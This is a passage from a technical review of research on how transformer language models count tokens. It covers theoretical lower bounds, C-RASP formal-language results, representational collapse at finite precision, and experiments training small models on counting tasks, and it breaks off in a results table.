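The square root of n appears in the theorem because the proof sets n = d. For a model of fixed dimension, the error grows faster, in proportion to n.

With d = 4,096, this lower bound is 0.11 for a list of 20 and 5.5 for a list of 1,000. Rounding would remove an error as small as 0.11, so the theorem does not predict failure on short lists. It also describes only the worst case at each length. In a list of many different tokens, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that typical interference can be small when few features are active, even if their directions overlap.

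Some transformers can count when d is smaller than T. CountAttend works at any d, and the designs by Behrens and colleagues handle 32 tokens in eight dimensions. Yehudai and colleagues describe d = T as the threshold between transformers that can count and those that cannot, which is too strong as a claim about all transformers. Theorem 4.2 rules out only one way of reading the count from a single average.

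### How many neurons an inversion needs

CountAttend avoids the limit on d, but its feed-forward layer must recover c from 1/c, and the construction uses 4n hidden neurons to do this. According to Lemma 4.4, any feed-forward layer with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons needs on the order of n neurons to compute 1/x for x between 1/n and 1 with an error below 1/2.

The output of such a layer, plotted against x, consists of straight pieces, and p neurons can produce at most p + 1 of them. The proof argues that no piece can stretch from 1/k to 1/(k − 3), so the number of pieces must grow in proportion to n. But this step fails for every k from 4 upwards. A straight line that gives the correct values at counts a and b lies above the curve 1/x by at most

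(√b − √a)²

between them. The proof needs a gap of at least 1, and between counts of 7 and 10 the gap is only 0.27. It reaches 1 between 81 and 100. If the line there is lowered by 1/2, it is never off by more than 1/2, so one piece covers twenty counts, with a tie at count 90 that a slightly shorter piece avoids.

About √n pieces are therefore enough, and by the same formula, substantially fewer are not. A layer needs roughly a hundred neurons to invert counts up to 10,000, whereas the original construction uses 40,000. Attention computes 1/c with some noise, but shorter pieces can accommodate it while the number of pieces still grows as √n. A feed-forward layer of fixed width can still invert counts only up to some limit, but that limit is far higher than the lemma suggests. A model that scores each possible count separately doesn't have this limit, because it needs no inversion.

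### How large the weights must be

Yehudai and colleagues also prove a bound for models with bounded weights (Theorem 4.5). Bounded weights limit a model's sensitivity K, the largest change in its output per unit of change in the input embeddings. If the embeddings have length at most R, a large vocabulary forces some of them close together. Let u and v be the closest pair, at distance ε.

Consider a list of n copies of u, and another of n − 1 copies of v followed by one u. The correct query counts are n and 1. The two inputs are only ε√(n − 1) apart, so the outputs can differ by at most K times that distance. For at least one of the lists, the error must then be at least

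½ (n − 1 − Kε√(n − 1))

Theorem 4.5 has this form. As T grows, ε and the subtracted term shrink, so the guaranteed error approaches n/2. The argument uses only K and R, so it holds at any depth. However, K can be very large in a deep model because each layer can amplify the changes made by the one before.

The vocabulary size T has a negligible effect at realistic values. The proof bounds ε by 2R/(T^(1/d) − 1), which improves on the obvious limit of 2R only if T exceeds 2^d, and no vocabulary comes near that size when d is 4096. The remaining condition is that a model that outputs the count as a number needs a sensitivity of at least about √n/(2R), which grows with the length n.

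Shaffy and colleagues calculate how quickly the weights must grow in their one-layer model for counting spaces. They set a separate limit on the length of each trainable vector and ask how high this limit must be for a single output number to round to the right count in every text of up to n characters. With d fixed, the limit must grow with n as follows.

| Attention | Normalisation | Vector length needed |
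|---|---|---|
| No softmax | None | Constant |
| Softmax | None | Order n |
| Softmax | Before attention, learned scale | Order n |
| Softmax | After attention, fixed scale | Order n^1.5 |
| Softmax | After attention, learned scale | Order n^0.75 |
| Softmax | Before attention, fixed scale | No length is enough beyond n of order e^√d |

Softmax requires large weights because a single output number has to undo its compression of high counts. After c spaces, attention outputs the fraction c/(c + γ), where γ is again the end token's relative weight. A linear output that multiplies this fraction by γ is too low by c²/(c + γ). To keep that error below 1/2 at a count of 100, γ has to exceed 19,900, so the model must multiply the fraction by about 20,000. This factor can be split equally between two vectors, the space's embedding and the output weights, so each needs a length of about 141.

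Normalisation after attention discards a vector's size, but it can help because it also cancels the softmax denominator. The remaining distortion depends on the square of the ratio between the spaces' contribution and the end token's. A ratio of 0.1 enlarges the softmax divisor by 10% but the normalisation divisor by only 0.5%. The necessary magnification therefore falls from order n² to order n^1.5. The output weights have to supply all of it if the normalisation's scale is fixed, but a learned scale can supply part of it.

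Shaffy and colleagues trained these models under different limits. The range of correct counts grew with the limit to the power 1.00 without normalisation and 0.68 with fixed normalisation after attention, close to the predicted 1 and 2/3. With a learned scale, the exponent was 1.00 instead of the predicted 4/3. At the larger limits, the trained models also counted correctly over smaller ranges than the hand-built weights guarantee, so the optimiser was restricting their range.

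If the model scores each count separately, none of these vectors has to grow with n, but the model stores one output vector per count. In the trained models, the correct count's smallest lead over any other count fell from about 10⁻³ at n = 100 to 10⁻⁶ at n = 1,000.

Shaffy and colleagues suggest that weight growth may also explain why models fail on texts longer than those in training. Weights just large enough for the training lengths may be too small for any correct solution at greater lengths. The researchers present this as a hypothesis about larger models because their proofs cover only a single attention layer.

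### Finding the most frequent token

Yehudai and colleagues prove a stricter limit for a harder task, in which the model must output the count of whichever token occurs most often. Theorem 5.1 applies to one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network of any width and depth. If the attention heads together output d numbers, each stored in b bits, a model that is correct on every list must satisfy

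d·b ≥ constant × min(T, n)

The proof uses a known result about communication. In the set-disjointness problem, Alice and Bob each hold a string of n bits and want to know whether both have a 1 in the same place. Andrew Yao's 1979 work shows that they must exchange at least n bits in the worst case.

A transformer that finds the highest count would let Alice and Bob determine whether their strings have a 1 in the same place. Each writes half of the input list, using a shared token for that place for each 1 and a token that appears nowhere else for each 0. If Alice holds 101 and Bob holds 011, Alice writes s₁ y₂ s₃ and Bob writes z₁ s₂ s₃. The token s₃ occurs twice because both strings have a 1 in third place. If the strings shared no 1, every token would occur once, and the highest count would be 1 instead of 2.

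They can also run the transformer jointly at the last position without revealing their halves in full:

1. Alice adds up the exponentiated attention scores for her tokens and sends Bob the sum, one number per head.
2. Bob adds his own scores and returns the total, which is the softmax denominator.
3. Alice sends her part of the weighted average, d numbers in all.
4. Bob adds his part and runs the feed-forward network alone.

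The exchange takes on the order of d·b bits, and by Yao's result this number cannot be much smaller than n. A bigger feed-forward network does not help, because Bob runs it without further messages. The bound depends on the vocabulary size because the encoding needs three tokens for each position in the strings.

This limit is loose for actual models. A layer with 4,096 dimensions and 16-bit numbers outputs 65,536 bits, more than the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, so the theorem does not rule out even a one-layer model of that size. But at fixed precision and for long lists, the required dimension grows in proportion to T, and d = T is enough (Theorem 5.3). One head builds the inventory with about log n bits of precision, and a feed-forward layer with on the order of T² neurons finds its largest entry.

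A second attention layer can replace that wide feed-forward layer. The first layer counts how often the token at each position occurs, and the second uses softmax to pick out the largest count. This also needs d ≥ T if the first layer relies on orthogonal embeddings. Theorem 5.2 covers models of any depth, but it shows only that their sensitivity must grow at least in proportion to √n.

Yehudai and colleagues conjecture that two layers cannot find the highest count with far fewer dimensions than tokens, but they do not prove it. There is no obvious way to extend the communication proof to this case. After the first layer, every position's vector can depend on both halves of the list, so Alice and Bob would have to exchange messages about every position.

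## What formal models say about masking, depth and numerical precision

The limits in the previous section concern particular designs, most of them with one attention layer. Some researchers describe whole classes of transformers with small programming languages, in which each instruction matches something that an attention or feed-forward layer can do. A program for a task can be translated into a transformer that performs it. If the language matches a class of transformers exactly, a proof that no program can perform a task also proves that no transformer in that class can.

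### RASP

Weiss and colleagues posed the histogram task in RASP, where one instruction selects the positions that hold the same token and a second counts them. The counting instruction is shorthand for the reciprocal method described earlier.

A RASP program also indicates how many layers a counting task needs. In the double histogram task, the model must output how many distinct tokens occur exactly as often as the current one. In "aaabbccdef", the answer at b is 2, because b and c both occur twice. The program has to finish the first set of counts before it can compare them, so it needs two layers. Models with two layers and two heads averaged 99.0% accuracy. One-layer models averaged 40.5% with the same number of heads and dimensions, and 83.5% with twice as many of both.

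RASP assumes too much for proofs about actual transformers. In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) list three of its strong assumptions: attention can ignore unselected positions completely, the selection condition need not be a dot product, and a feed-forward layer can compute any function. The last assumption removes all the limits on neurons derived in the previous section.

### Balanced brackets, line by line

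Yang and Chiang designed a stricter language, C-RASP. Its programs keep truth values and whole-number counts at each position. Only one instruction moves information between positions, and it counts the positions, up to and including the current one, where a condition holds. All other instructions add, subtract and compare counts, or combine truth values, at a single position. C-RASP is equivalent to a counting logic whose formulas express conditions such as "more As than Bs so far".

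Their program for balanced brackets has seven lines. Brackets are balanced if there are as many opening as closing brackets and, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The string ")(" meets only the first condition.

| Line | Value at each position | Sublayer | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening brackets so far | Attention, block 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
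| 2 | Closing brackets so far | Attention, block 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Violation: line 1 < line 2 | Feed-forward, block 1 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | Violations so far | Attention, block 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | No violations: line 4 = 0 | Feed-forward, block 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 6 | Equal numbers: line 1 = line 2 | Feed-forward, block 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 7 | Lines 5 and 6 both hold | Feed-forward, block 2 | no | yes | no | no |

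The answer is read from the last position, where the numbers are equal, so only line 4 shows the earlier violation. This requires a causal mask, because without one, and without position signals, every position would receive the totals for the whole text, and ")(" would be indistinguishable from "()".

For lines 1 and 2, attention gives equal weight to the start token and every position so far, so a count c at position i becomes c/(i + 1). At the third position, counts of 1 and 2 become 1/4 and 2/4. The feed-forward layer can compare these shares without recovering the counts, because both have the same denominator. The same holds for any linear inequality between counts, such as "As plus Bs outnumber twice the Cs". The start token's share is 1/(i + 1), so the layer can test for at least five As by comparing the share of As with five times that share.

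C-RASP can express the query count as an inventory, in which the program counts each distinct token on a separate line and then picks the current token's line. The program's length grows with T, and so does the transformer, because the standard translation uses two dimensions per program variable, plus a constant, according to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026). The program's final output is also a truth value, so reporting an exact count takes one test for each possible answer, and a program of fixed size can report counts only up to some limit.

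### Layer normalisation as an amplifier

At position 999, one extra bracket changes a share by only 0.001, but the second block needs a clear yes or no to count violations. Yang and Chiang's feed-forward layer uses the fact that counts are whole numbers. If X is the number of closing brackets minus the number of opening ones, X is either at least 1 or at most 0. The layer computes

[min(0.5, X − 0.5) − min(0, X)] / (i + 1)

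which equals 0.5/(i + 1) for a violation and −0.5/(i + 1) otherwise. ReLU neurons can do this because min(x, y) = x − max(0, x − y).

The layer also sets every other stored value to one of these two numbers. Each value has a copy with the opposite sign, so the mean is zero and the standard deviation is 0.5/(i + 1). Layer normalisation divides by this standard deviation and turns every component into +1 or −1. Normalisation erased a count stored as size in the coloured-grid experiments, but here it removes the unwanted denominator and keeps the sign. The earlier counts are also lost, so later blocks receive only truth values.

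With this method, Yang and Chiang prove that a softmax transformer can run any C-RASP program on texts of any length. The transformer needs a causal mask, a start token and exact arithmetic, but no position signals, and it needs no more blocks than the program has levels of nested counting. It also normalises after each layer, whereas current models normalise before. When normalising, standard software adds a small constant to the variance, often 10⁻⁵, to avoid dividing by zero. This limits the magnification to about 316, so at position 999 the components would reach only about 0.16 instead of 1.

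### Products of counts

C-RASP can compare sums of counts but not products. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers can test any combination of polynomial inequalities between counts, without a mask or position signals. This is possible because each text in the proof ends with a special marker that occurs exactly once. Such a transformer has access only to proportions, as in the averaging argument, but it can compare them with the marker's proportion.

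The transformer multiplies by averaging repeatedly. Suppose a text contains three As, seven Bs and the end marker, and the model must test whether the number of As squared exceeds the number of Bs.

1. The first attention layer averages the text, which gives every position the shares 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for the marker.
2. The feed-forward layer keeps the share of A at positions that hold an A and replaces it with zero elsewhere. A neuron does this by computing max(0, u − (1 − v)), where u is the share and v is 1 at an A and 0 elsewhere.
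3. The second attention layer averages the results. Three of the eleven positions hold 3/11, so the average is 9/121. The same steps with the marker's share at the B positions give 7/121.
4. The last feed-forward layer compares 9/121 with 7/121.

A polynomial of degree d needs at most d attention layers. It also needs higher numerical precision, because the smallest difference the model must detect in an input of n tokens is 1/(n + 1)^d, or about one millionth for a quadratic test on 1,000 tokens. Sälzer and colleagues note that their construction still works if the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length.

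They also trained models to test whether the number of Bs is at most the k-th power of the number of As, for k from 1 to 5. Accuracy was at least 99% on texts of up to 500 letters, the training range, and between 94% and 97% on texts of 501 to 1,000. They conclude that C-RASP covers only part of what transformers learn efficiently. The results on longer texts are weak evidence for this, because a model could pass by learning linear rules, which C-RASP can express. At those lengths, the test with k = 5 reduces to "at least four As", and with k = 2 the boundary between texts that meet the condition and texts that don't stays within half a token of a straight line.

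### What another block adds

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) identifies a class of transformers in which a model with k blocks can do exactly what a C-RASP program with k levels of nested counting can do. These transformers have a causal mask and a start token but no position signals. They round every number to a fixed precision except inside attention, where they compute the softmax sums exactly and round only the result, because otherwise all attention weights would become zero beyond some length.

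They used the match to prove that each additional block lets transformers recognise more. The proof uses texts made of alternating runs of a and b, such as "aabbba", which has three runs. For every k ≥ 1, a transformer with k + 1 blocks can recognise the texts with exactly k + 1 runs that start with a, but no transformer with k blocks can do so for texts of every length.

The proof treats each prefix of a text as a point, with the number of a's on one axis and the number of b's on the other. Each inequality that the first block tests divides this plane along a straight line. If the text is long enough, some large rectangle lies between the lines, so the first block's tests give the same answers everywhere inside it. Within that rectangle, only the remaining k − 1 blocks can distinguish one text from another. Repeating the step leaves a single block that has to tell "b…ba…a" from "a…ab…b"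 in the middle of a text. It cannot, because one level of counting depends only on the totals and the last token, and the totals are equal.

Yang and colleagues trained models on texts of 201 to 250 letters to predict which letters could come next. In this slightly easier version of the task, k blocks should handle k + 2 runs but not k + 3. One block reached 100% on three runs and 22% on four, and two blocks reached 100% on four and 51% on five. The boundary was less sharp in deeper models. Six blocks still reached 66% on nine runs, one more than they should handle in theory, while ten blocks reached only 62% on twelve, which they should handle.

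The hierarchy also holds for three common kinds of position signal, with a different family of test texts. But Yang and colleagues expect its limits to appear only on extremely long inputs. Depth matters for counting when the items themselves depend on other counts, as bracket violations do, whereas a plain tally needs one level.

### Programs that carry over to longer texts

A transformer that can do a task at every length may still learn a rule that works only at the lengths in its training data. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, using an idealised learner. The learner starts with all transformers that have room for n tokens and do the task perfectly on texts of up to n/2 tokens. It then picks one that nearly minimises a penalty on layers, heads, precision, weight size and attention between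 distant positions. If a C-RASP program for the task exists, the chosen transformer is correct on texts of up to n tokens for every large enough n.

The theorem covers causal transformers with no position signal or with a learned vector for each position. With learned vectors, the program may also use nearby positions and periodic patterns. The theorem assumes that the model runs the same algorithm wherever the task starts in the text, and that attention scores grow with the logarithm of the length. Huang and colleagues' learner does not use gradient descent. They leave out layer normalisation but allow neurons whose output jumps from 0 to 1, which magnify small differences as well as layer normalisation does.

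Programs exist for "more As than Bs" and for balanced brackets, but not for parity (whether a count is even). Huang and colleagues trained models on 17 simple formal languages, using texts of up to 50 tokens, and measured generalisation at 101 to 150 tokens. The models generalised on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found programs, and failed on the four for which they had proved that none exists.

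The theorem does not specify how long the training texts must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length for every C-RASP program, and that even a restricted class of transformers requires exponentially long training texts. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) therefore treats C-RASP as too broad for such estimates and studies fixed-precision transformers instead. These results describe worst cases over all programs, so they do not imply that a simple comparison of two counts needs long training texts.

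C-RASP also does not capture some of what attention can do. Its counting instruction corresponds to uniform attention, so it describes inventory-based counting well. It has no direct equivalent of relation-based counting, in which the weights depend on which tokens match. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, prove that C-RASP needs programs of exponential size for a retrieval task that softmax attention solves efficiently. They also trained small transformers on a related task that C-RASP predicts to be hard, and these generalised to longer texts. On parity, their models failed to fit even the training data, which suggests that optimisation fails before any limit on generalisation matters. Across the seven theories they compared, predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy, since training may never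 find a solution that can be built by hand.

### When rounding merges neighbouring counts

Language models often store numbers in the 16-bit format bfloat16, which has eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring numbers in this format are 0.0039 apart. If a model adds the start token's share, 1/(1 + c) for a count of c, to a component in that range, the sums for counts of 15 and 16 may round to the same number, because the two shares differ by only 0.0037. Later layers cannot magnify a difference that rounding has removed. If the share is stored in its own component, neighbouring counts stay distinct up to about 180, because numbers in this format are closer together near zero.

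Barbero and colleagues prove a general version of this problem, which they call representational collapse. They compare a text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. If all vectors and attention scores stay bounded and the influence of the position signal fades to zero with distance, the final vectors of the two texts become arbitrarily close as the text grows. This happens because the last position holds the same token in both texts, and the extra copy changes the attention average less and less. At finite precision the two vectors eventually become identical, so the model gives both texts the same count, which must be wrong for at least one of them. Rotary position signals, which many current models use, don't strictly meet the fading condition because they vary periodically with distance.

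This theorem and the bracket program seem to contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions about normalisation. The program's output must change from yes to no when one extra closing bracket is added to a text of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, and the same is true at any length. Yang and Chiang use an exact version of normalisation that can magnify any difference, however small. Barbero and colleagues argue that representations that are close at one layer stay close at the next, which holds only if there is a limit to how much normalisation can magnify differences. Deployed models have such a limit because they add a small constant to the variance.

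Barbero and colleagues also measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open model from 2024. They asked it to count the ones in a row of ones and compared its final-layer vectors for rows that differed in length by one digit. At about 50 ones, the difference between the vectors was close to the smallest that the number format could represent. Varying the digits delayed this collapse. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart, but the researchers did not test whether commas improve counting.

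Collapse explains why a model might confuse 50 with 51, but not why it would make larger errors. When Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 similar counting tasks, its most common answer by far was 100. They suggest that the model was estimating rather than counting.

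## Small models trained to count: type of attention and layer sizes

Because none of these proofs predicts what a model will learn from examples, Behrens and colleagues trained almost 6,000 small models on the histogram task. They varied the type of attention and the layer sizes, and compared the results with the sizes their hand-built weights require.

### Six designs on one grid

All models in the main experiment had one block and processed sequences of ten tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32. The embedding dimension d and the number of hidden neurons p each took fourteen values: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 23, 32, 45, 64, 91 and 128. For each of the 196 combinations, the researchers trained five models of every design from different random starting weights. Each model trained for 500 epochs of 10,000 newly generated sequences, five million in all, and was then tested on 3,000 more. There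 are about 10¹⁵ possible sequences, so no model could succeed by memorising them.

The researchers also made every count from 1 to 10 about equally common, so a model that always gives the same answer is right only about 10% of the time. To do this, they split the ten positions into groups of random sizes, gave each group its own token and shuffled the result. If they had drawn each of the ten tokens at random from the 32, three-quarters of positions would hold a token that occurs only once, and a model that always answered "1" would be right 75% of the time.

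The designs differ in how they mix positions. Fixed mixing uses a learned table of 100 weights, one for each pair of positions. The table is the same for every sequence, so its weights cannot depend on which tokens match. Dot-product attention computes the weights from the tokens. The researchers trained both kinds with and without softmax, and the dot-product models also with a start token.

| Mixing | Softmax | Start token | Hidden neurons needed for 99–100% accuracy when d is at least about T |
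|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | No | About 32 |
| Fixed | Yes | No | About 32 |
| Dot-product | No | No | 1 |
| Dot-product | Yes | No | About 32 |
| Dot-product | No | Yes | 1 |
| Dot-product | Yes | Yes | 1 |

These requirements agree with the hand-built designs. Adding only softmax to dot-product attention increased the number of neurons needed from one to about 32. The softmax models still learned to compare tokens and gave matching pairs more weight than others. But one neuron could not extract the count from the result, as expected from the symmetry argument. Adding a start token reduced the number needed to one again.

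Behrens and colleagues describe relation-based counting as more efficient, which is true of the feed-forward layer but not always of the whole model. At d = 32, dot-product attention has two 32 × 32 matrices with 2,048 parameters in total, while the fixed table has 100. Including embeddings and feed-forward weights, a dot-product model with one hidden neuron has 3,125 parameters, and a fixed-mixing model with 32 hidden neurons has 2,510. A relation-based model can be much smaller when d can be reduced. With softmax, a start token, one hidden neuron and d = 8, the smallest size the binary construction allows, it has 421 parameters.

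### Inside the trained models

Matching size requirements are only indirect evidence that the trained models use the two methods, so the researchers examined the attention weights of some of the most accurate models and tested their feed-forward layers separately.

The best model with two hidden neurons used softmax, a start token and d = 45, and reached 99.9% accuracy. At each position, its attention weight on the start token took a different value for each count, so this weight could represent the count. The hand-built design gives matching tokens more attention than different ones, but this model gave them less. More copies of a token therefore leave more attention for the start token, so its weight should rise with the count instead of falling.

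Such a model in effect measures how many tokens differ from the one it is counting. This works as long as every sequence has ten tokens. If a token occurs three times in a sequence of twelve, nine tokens differ from it. The same is true of a token that occurs once in a sequence of ten, so the model could confuse the two cases.

To find out what the feed-forward layer responds to, Behrens and colleagues gave it artificial inputs of the form

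B + α · start + (1 − α) · D

where each name stands for that token's learned embedding. The first B imitates the residual connection, and the rest imitates an attention output with weight α on the start token. As they changed α, the predicted count changed with it, and at each value of α that attention produces for a particular count, the prediction was correct. The result was the same with other tokens in place of D. Because the researchers set the layer's input themselves, this is causal evidence that the layer reads the count from the start token's share, which a linear probe could not have provided.

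The same kind of test gave a different result for a model with softmax but no start token (d = p = 32, 99.47% accuracy). The researchers mixed the embeddings of B, C and D in varying proportions and added one of them again as the residual copy. The prediction depended strongly on that token's proportion and only weakly on the other two. This is expected of an inventory, where the residual copy determines which token's share the layer extracts. The boundaries between predicted counts were unevenly spaced, as expected after softmax.

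A model with fixed mixing and softmax behaved almost identically. With 64 distinct tokens and d = p = 128, it was 99.97% accurate. Its learned table gave a weight of about 0.08 to a position's own token and about 0.11 to each other token, close to the equal weights of 0.1 in the hand-built version. The lower weight on the position itself does no harm because that position always holds a match, so it shifts the value by the same amount for every count.

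The trained weights did not reproduce the hand-built ones exactly. In the hand-built model, one neuron per token represents the count, and each output score is a linear function of that neuron's value. In some fixed-mixing models with perfect accuracy, the output scores did not change linearly with the count, which suggests that several neurons represented it together. The researchers inspected only a few models, chosen for their accuracy, so these results provide little evidence of what the less accurate models had learned.

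### When both methods are possible

A dot-product model without softmax can count with one neuron, but one with 32 or more could also keep an inventory, so we cannot tell from the size requirements which method it uses. The extra neurons did not help, as the best accuracy of these models fell from 100% to 99% once p reached T.

Behrens and colleagues examined the input weights of the feed-forward layer to find out which counting method each model used. The singular values of a weight matrix measure how much it scales inputs along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The weights should have 32 large singular values, one for each token, if the model keeps an inventory, and only one if it uses relation-based counting. The researchers computed the singular values for all models with at least 99% accuracy and with d and p of at least 32.

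In models that can only keep an inventory, the first 32 singular values were larger than the rest. In models capable of both methods, the largest value was often far above the others, as expected if the model counts along a single direction, but the values still dropped slightly after the 32nd. This fits a mixture of the two methods, though the researchers leave the question open. Singular values describe what a layer could respond to, so a direction with a large value may still have little effect on the answer. A more direct test would be to remove the dominant direction from these models and measure how much accuracy falls.

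### Fewer dimensions, longer sequences and a second block

Several designs came close to perfect accuracy with fewer dimensions than tokens. Dot-product models without softmax did so from about d = 12 when they had enough neurons for an inventory. With softmax, even fewer dimensions were enough, and the smallest successful models had close to the seven or eight dimensions of the binary construction. Behrens and colleagues therefore stress that softmax and start tokens make models more robust when the embedding dimension is small.

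Training did not reliably find these small solutions. When d and p were both below 32, the accuracy of models with softmax and a start token varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting weights and training data. Some runs came close to 100%, so a low average at a given size does not mean that a model of that size cannot count. The successful models also depended on suitable embeddings. With random embeddings kept fixed during training, accuracy was worse for d < T, and models with softmax and a start token lost a lot of accuracy at some sizes.

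Dot-product models without softmax, trained on 64 distinct tokens with p = 128, overcounted when a smaller d made the embeddings overlap too much. The hand-built inventory for this design also overcounts, because its count includes the squares of the overlaps, which can only add to the total.

With 32 distinct tokens, accuracy was only slightly worse for sequences of length n = 15 than for n = 10, but it was much worse for all designs at n = 30. Models without softmax also fell far short of what is theoretically possible. The grid still included models with d and p of 32 or more, for which hand-built solutions exist at any fixed length, so a shortage of dimensions or neurons cannot explain this shortfall. Behrens and colleagues suspect that the larger number of possible inputs makes training harder. In some of these results, accuracy seemed to fall and then recover as d increased, a pattern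 called double descent.

They also trained models in which the attention and feed-forward layers appear twice, with separate weights each time. Accuracy was generally better, and perfect models occurred over a slightly wider range of sizes, but the differences between the designs remained.

This is weak evidence about what a second block would do in a language model, because these two-block models have no residual connection around the feed-forward layer. The second block receives only what passes through the p hidden neurons of the first. With p = 1, a single number per position has to encode both the count so far and the identity of the token. In a standard transformer, the residual stream would carry the token past the feed-forward layer unchanged.

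### Models with a causal mask and position signals

The models described so far have no causal mask or position signal, and each design's input sequences all have the same length. They therefore cannot show whether softmax attention needs an inventory in a language model, where a single neuron could read a signal from a distinctive first token or a position tag. One or two blocks are also too few to study how later layers use or change a count.

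Behrens and colleagues prompted two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with lists of ten letters, months or animals. To match the two methods, some prompts mentioned comparing the items with one another and others mentioned summarising their occurrences. Both models did better when the question named the item than when it gave a position in the list. When given a position, they mostly answered 3. For some kinds of item, they rarely got counts above five right. We can't tell from these answers how the models count, and both models are far weaker than models from late 2026.

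Yehudai and colleagues trained small models on the query count. These models are closer to language models, with a causal mask, softmax, layer normalisation and a learned vector for each position. The embedding dimension was 16, 32 or 64, the length n was 50, 100 or 200, and the number of distinct tokens T ranged from 16 to 512. They trained each setting five times, with 3,000 updates on batches of 512 sequences. They measured the average error divided by the expected count, which is n/T + 1 because they ensured that the queried token occurred at least once.

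The paper's abstract describes a strict drop in performance at d = T, but its results section describes error that rises steadily with vocabulary size. A sharp drop would be hard to reconcile with the models that handled 32 tokens in about eight dimensions. But those models worked with much shorter lists, and the bound on interference in an inventory grows with list length.

The choice of data also makes the largest vocabularies a poor test of counting. Yehudai and colleagues drew tokens uniformly at random, so with 512 distinct tokens and a sequence length of 50, about nine in ten queried tokens occur exactly once. A model that always answered "1" would have a normalised error of about 0.09. With 16 distinct tokens, the best constant answer has an error of about 0.33. An error that indicates real counting with 16 distinct tokens can therefore be worse than that of a constant answer with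 512.

An earlier version of the paper avoids this problem by keeping the average count at ten. Yehudai and colleagues trained models with two blocks and four attention heads, with d from 8 to 128 and 20 vocabulary sizes from 5 to 150. For each d, they recorded the vocabulary size at which accuracy on 1,600 test sequences fell below 80%. This threshold rose roughly in proportion to d for both the query count and the count of the most frequent token.

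An inventory limited by its dimensions would produce a proportional rise. But to keep the average count constant, the researchers had to make the sequences ten times as long as the vocabulary, so a model with 150 distinct tokens had to process 1,500 tokens. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a larger vocabulary from that of a longer text. These models also had to output the count through a linear projection instead of producing a separate score for each possible count. A relation-based solution would then need to invert 1/c, which the models with one score per count could avoid.

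### Tokens and lengths absent from training

Yehudai and colleagues also trained models on 32 distinct tokens and sequences of length 50, then tested them with up to 64 distinct tokens or lengths of up to 400. The models failed both with more distinct tokens and with longer sequences.

As the paper's appendix points out, a standard model fails on larger vocabularies because it learns a separate embedding for every token. If token 64 never occurred in training, its embedding is still random. The same problem probably contributes to the failure on longer texts, since training on sequences of 50 does not adjust the vectors for much later positions.

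The researchers tested two other ways of representing tokens. One treats each token as a number on a continuous scale, and the other assigns it a random vector that stays fixed during training. With either method, the models could count tokens they had never seen, and their absolute error stayed flat as the vocabulary grew.

The success on new tokens with random vectors suggests that those models had learned relation-based counting, although Yehudai and colleagues did not inspect the weights. Attention can compare any two vectors, including new ones, whereas an inventory has no neuron for a token that was absent from training. The researchers conclude that separate learned embeddings are the main obstacle to counting unseen tokens. This obstacle matters less for language models, whose training data includes most of their vocabulary, and it is separate from the shortage of dimensions when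 d < T.

In the current version of the paper, models trained to find the count of the most frequent token barely did better than guessing, even with 16 distinct tokens. The models had three blocks and three heads and were trained on sequences of 50 tokens. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the result to the architecture, which they consider poorly suited to comparing many running counts at once.

Their other results make insufficient training a more likely explanation. Some of these models had 64 dimensions for 16 tokens, four times as many as their construction needs. In the earlier version, two-block models exceeded 80% accuracy on the same task when the vocabulary was small enough. Both sets of models were trained on about 1.5 million sequences, but the earlier ones used batches of 16, which gave 100,000 updates instead of 3,000.

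## Small models trained to count: position signals, masking and recurrence

Position signals and causal masks can both supply the number that softmax averages away.

A position signal is the most direct way for a model to count. If the model has a learned vector for each position, the vector at position 10 marks the tenth item, and the feed-forward layer can map it to "10". This works only if every token is an item and the list always starts at the same position. In "a b a a", the last a is the third a but is at position 4, so a model that relies on position would give the count of a's as 4 instead of 3.

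With a causal mask, the model can get the number from the growing length of the text. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a unique first token receives a smaller share as the text grows, and the feed-forward layer can compare other tokens' shares with that one, as in the C-RASP programs.

### Counting past the training range

In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2025) trained causal transformers to output a running count at every position. The models had one, two or four blocks, each with d = 1,024 and a feed-forward layer of 4,096 hidden neurons. Every number was a single token. Training lists had 50 tokens in most tasks, and the test covered positions 51 to 100.

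- In plain counting, all items are identical. The training data also contain the sequence of numbers up to 100, so the model can learn that 51 follows 50.
- The helper task adds a second kind of item, which appears in lists of up to 100 during training.
- In shifted-start counting, the list opens with a number such as 20, and the count continues from there. The model practises every output up to 100 but never sees more than 50 items.
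- Modular counting asks only for the last digit of the count.
- Selective counting mixes ten kinds of token and asks for a separate running count of each. No token occurs more than ten times, so only the length of the list is new in the test.
- A last task combines selective and modular counting, with four kinds of token, counts modulo 4, and lists of 64 in training and 128 in the test.

The researchers compared five options for the position signal. The model either had no signal or added a fixed pattern of waves (sinusoidal), a learned vector, or a single number in one component (scalar). The fifth option was rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position. In training, position numbers started from a random value, so the model got some practice with later positions and a fixed mapping from position to count would not work.

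Accuracy beyond the training range, in per cent, was as follows for four-block models:

| Task | None | Sinusoidal | Learned | Rotary | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helper item | 100 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 100 | 99.8 |
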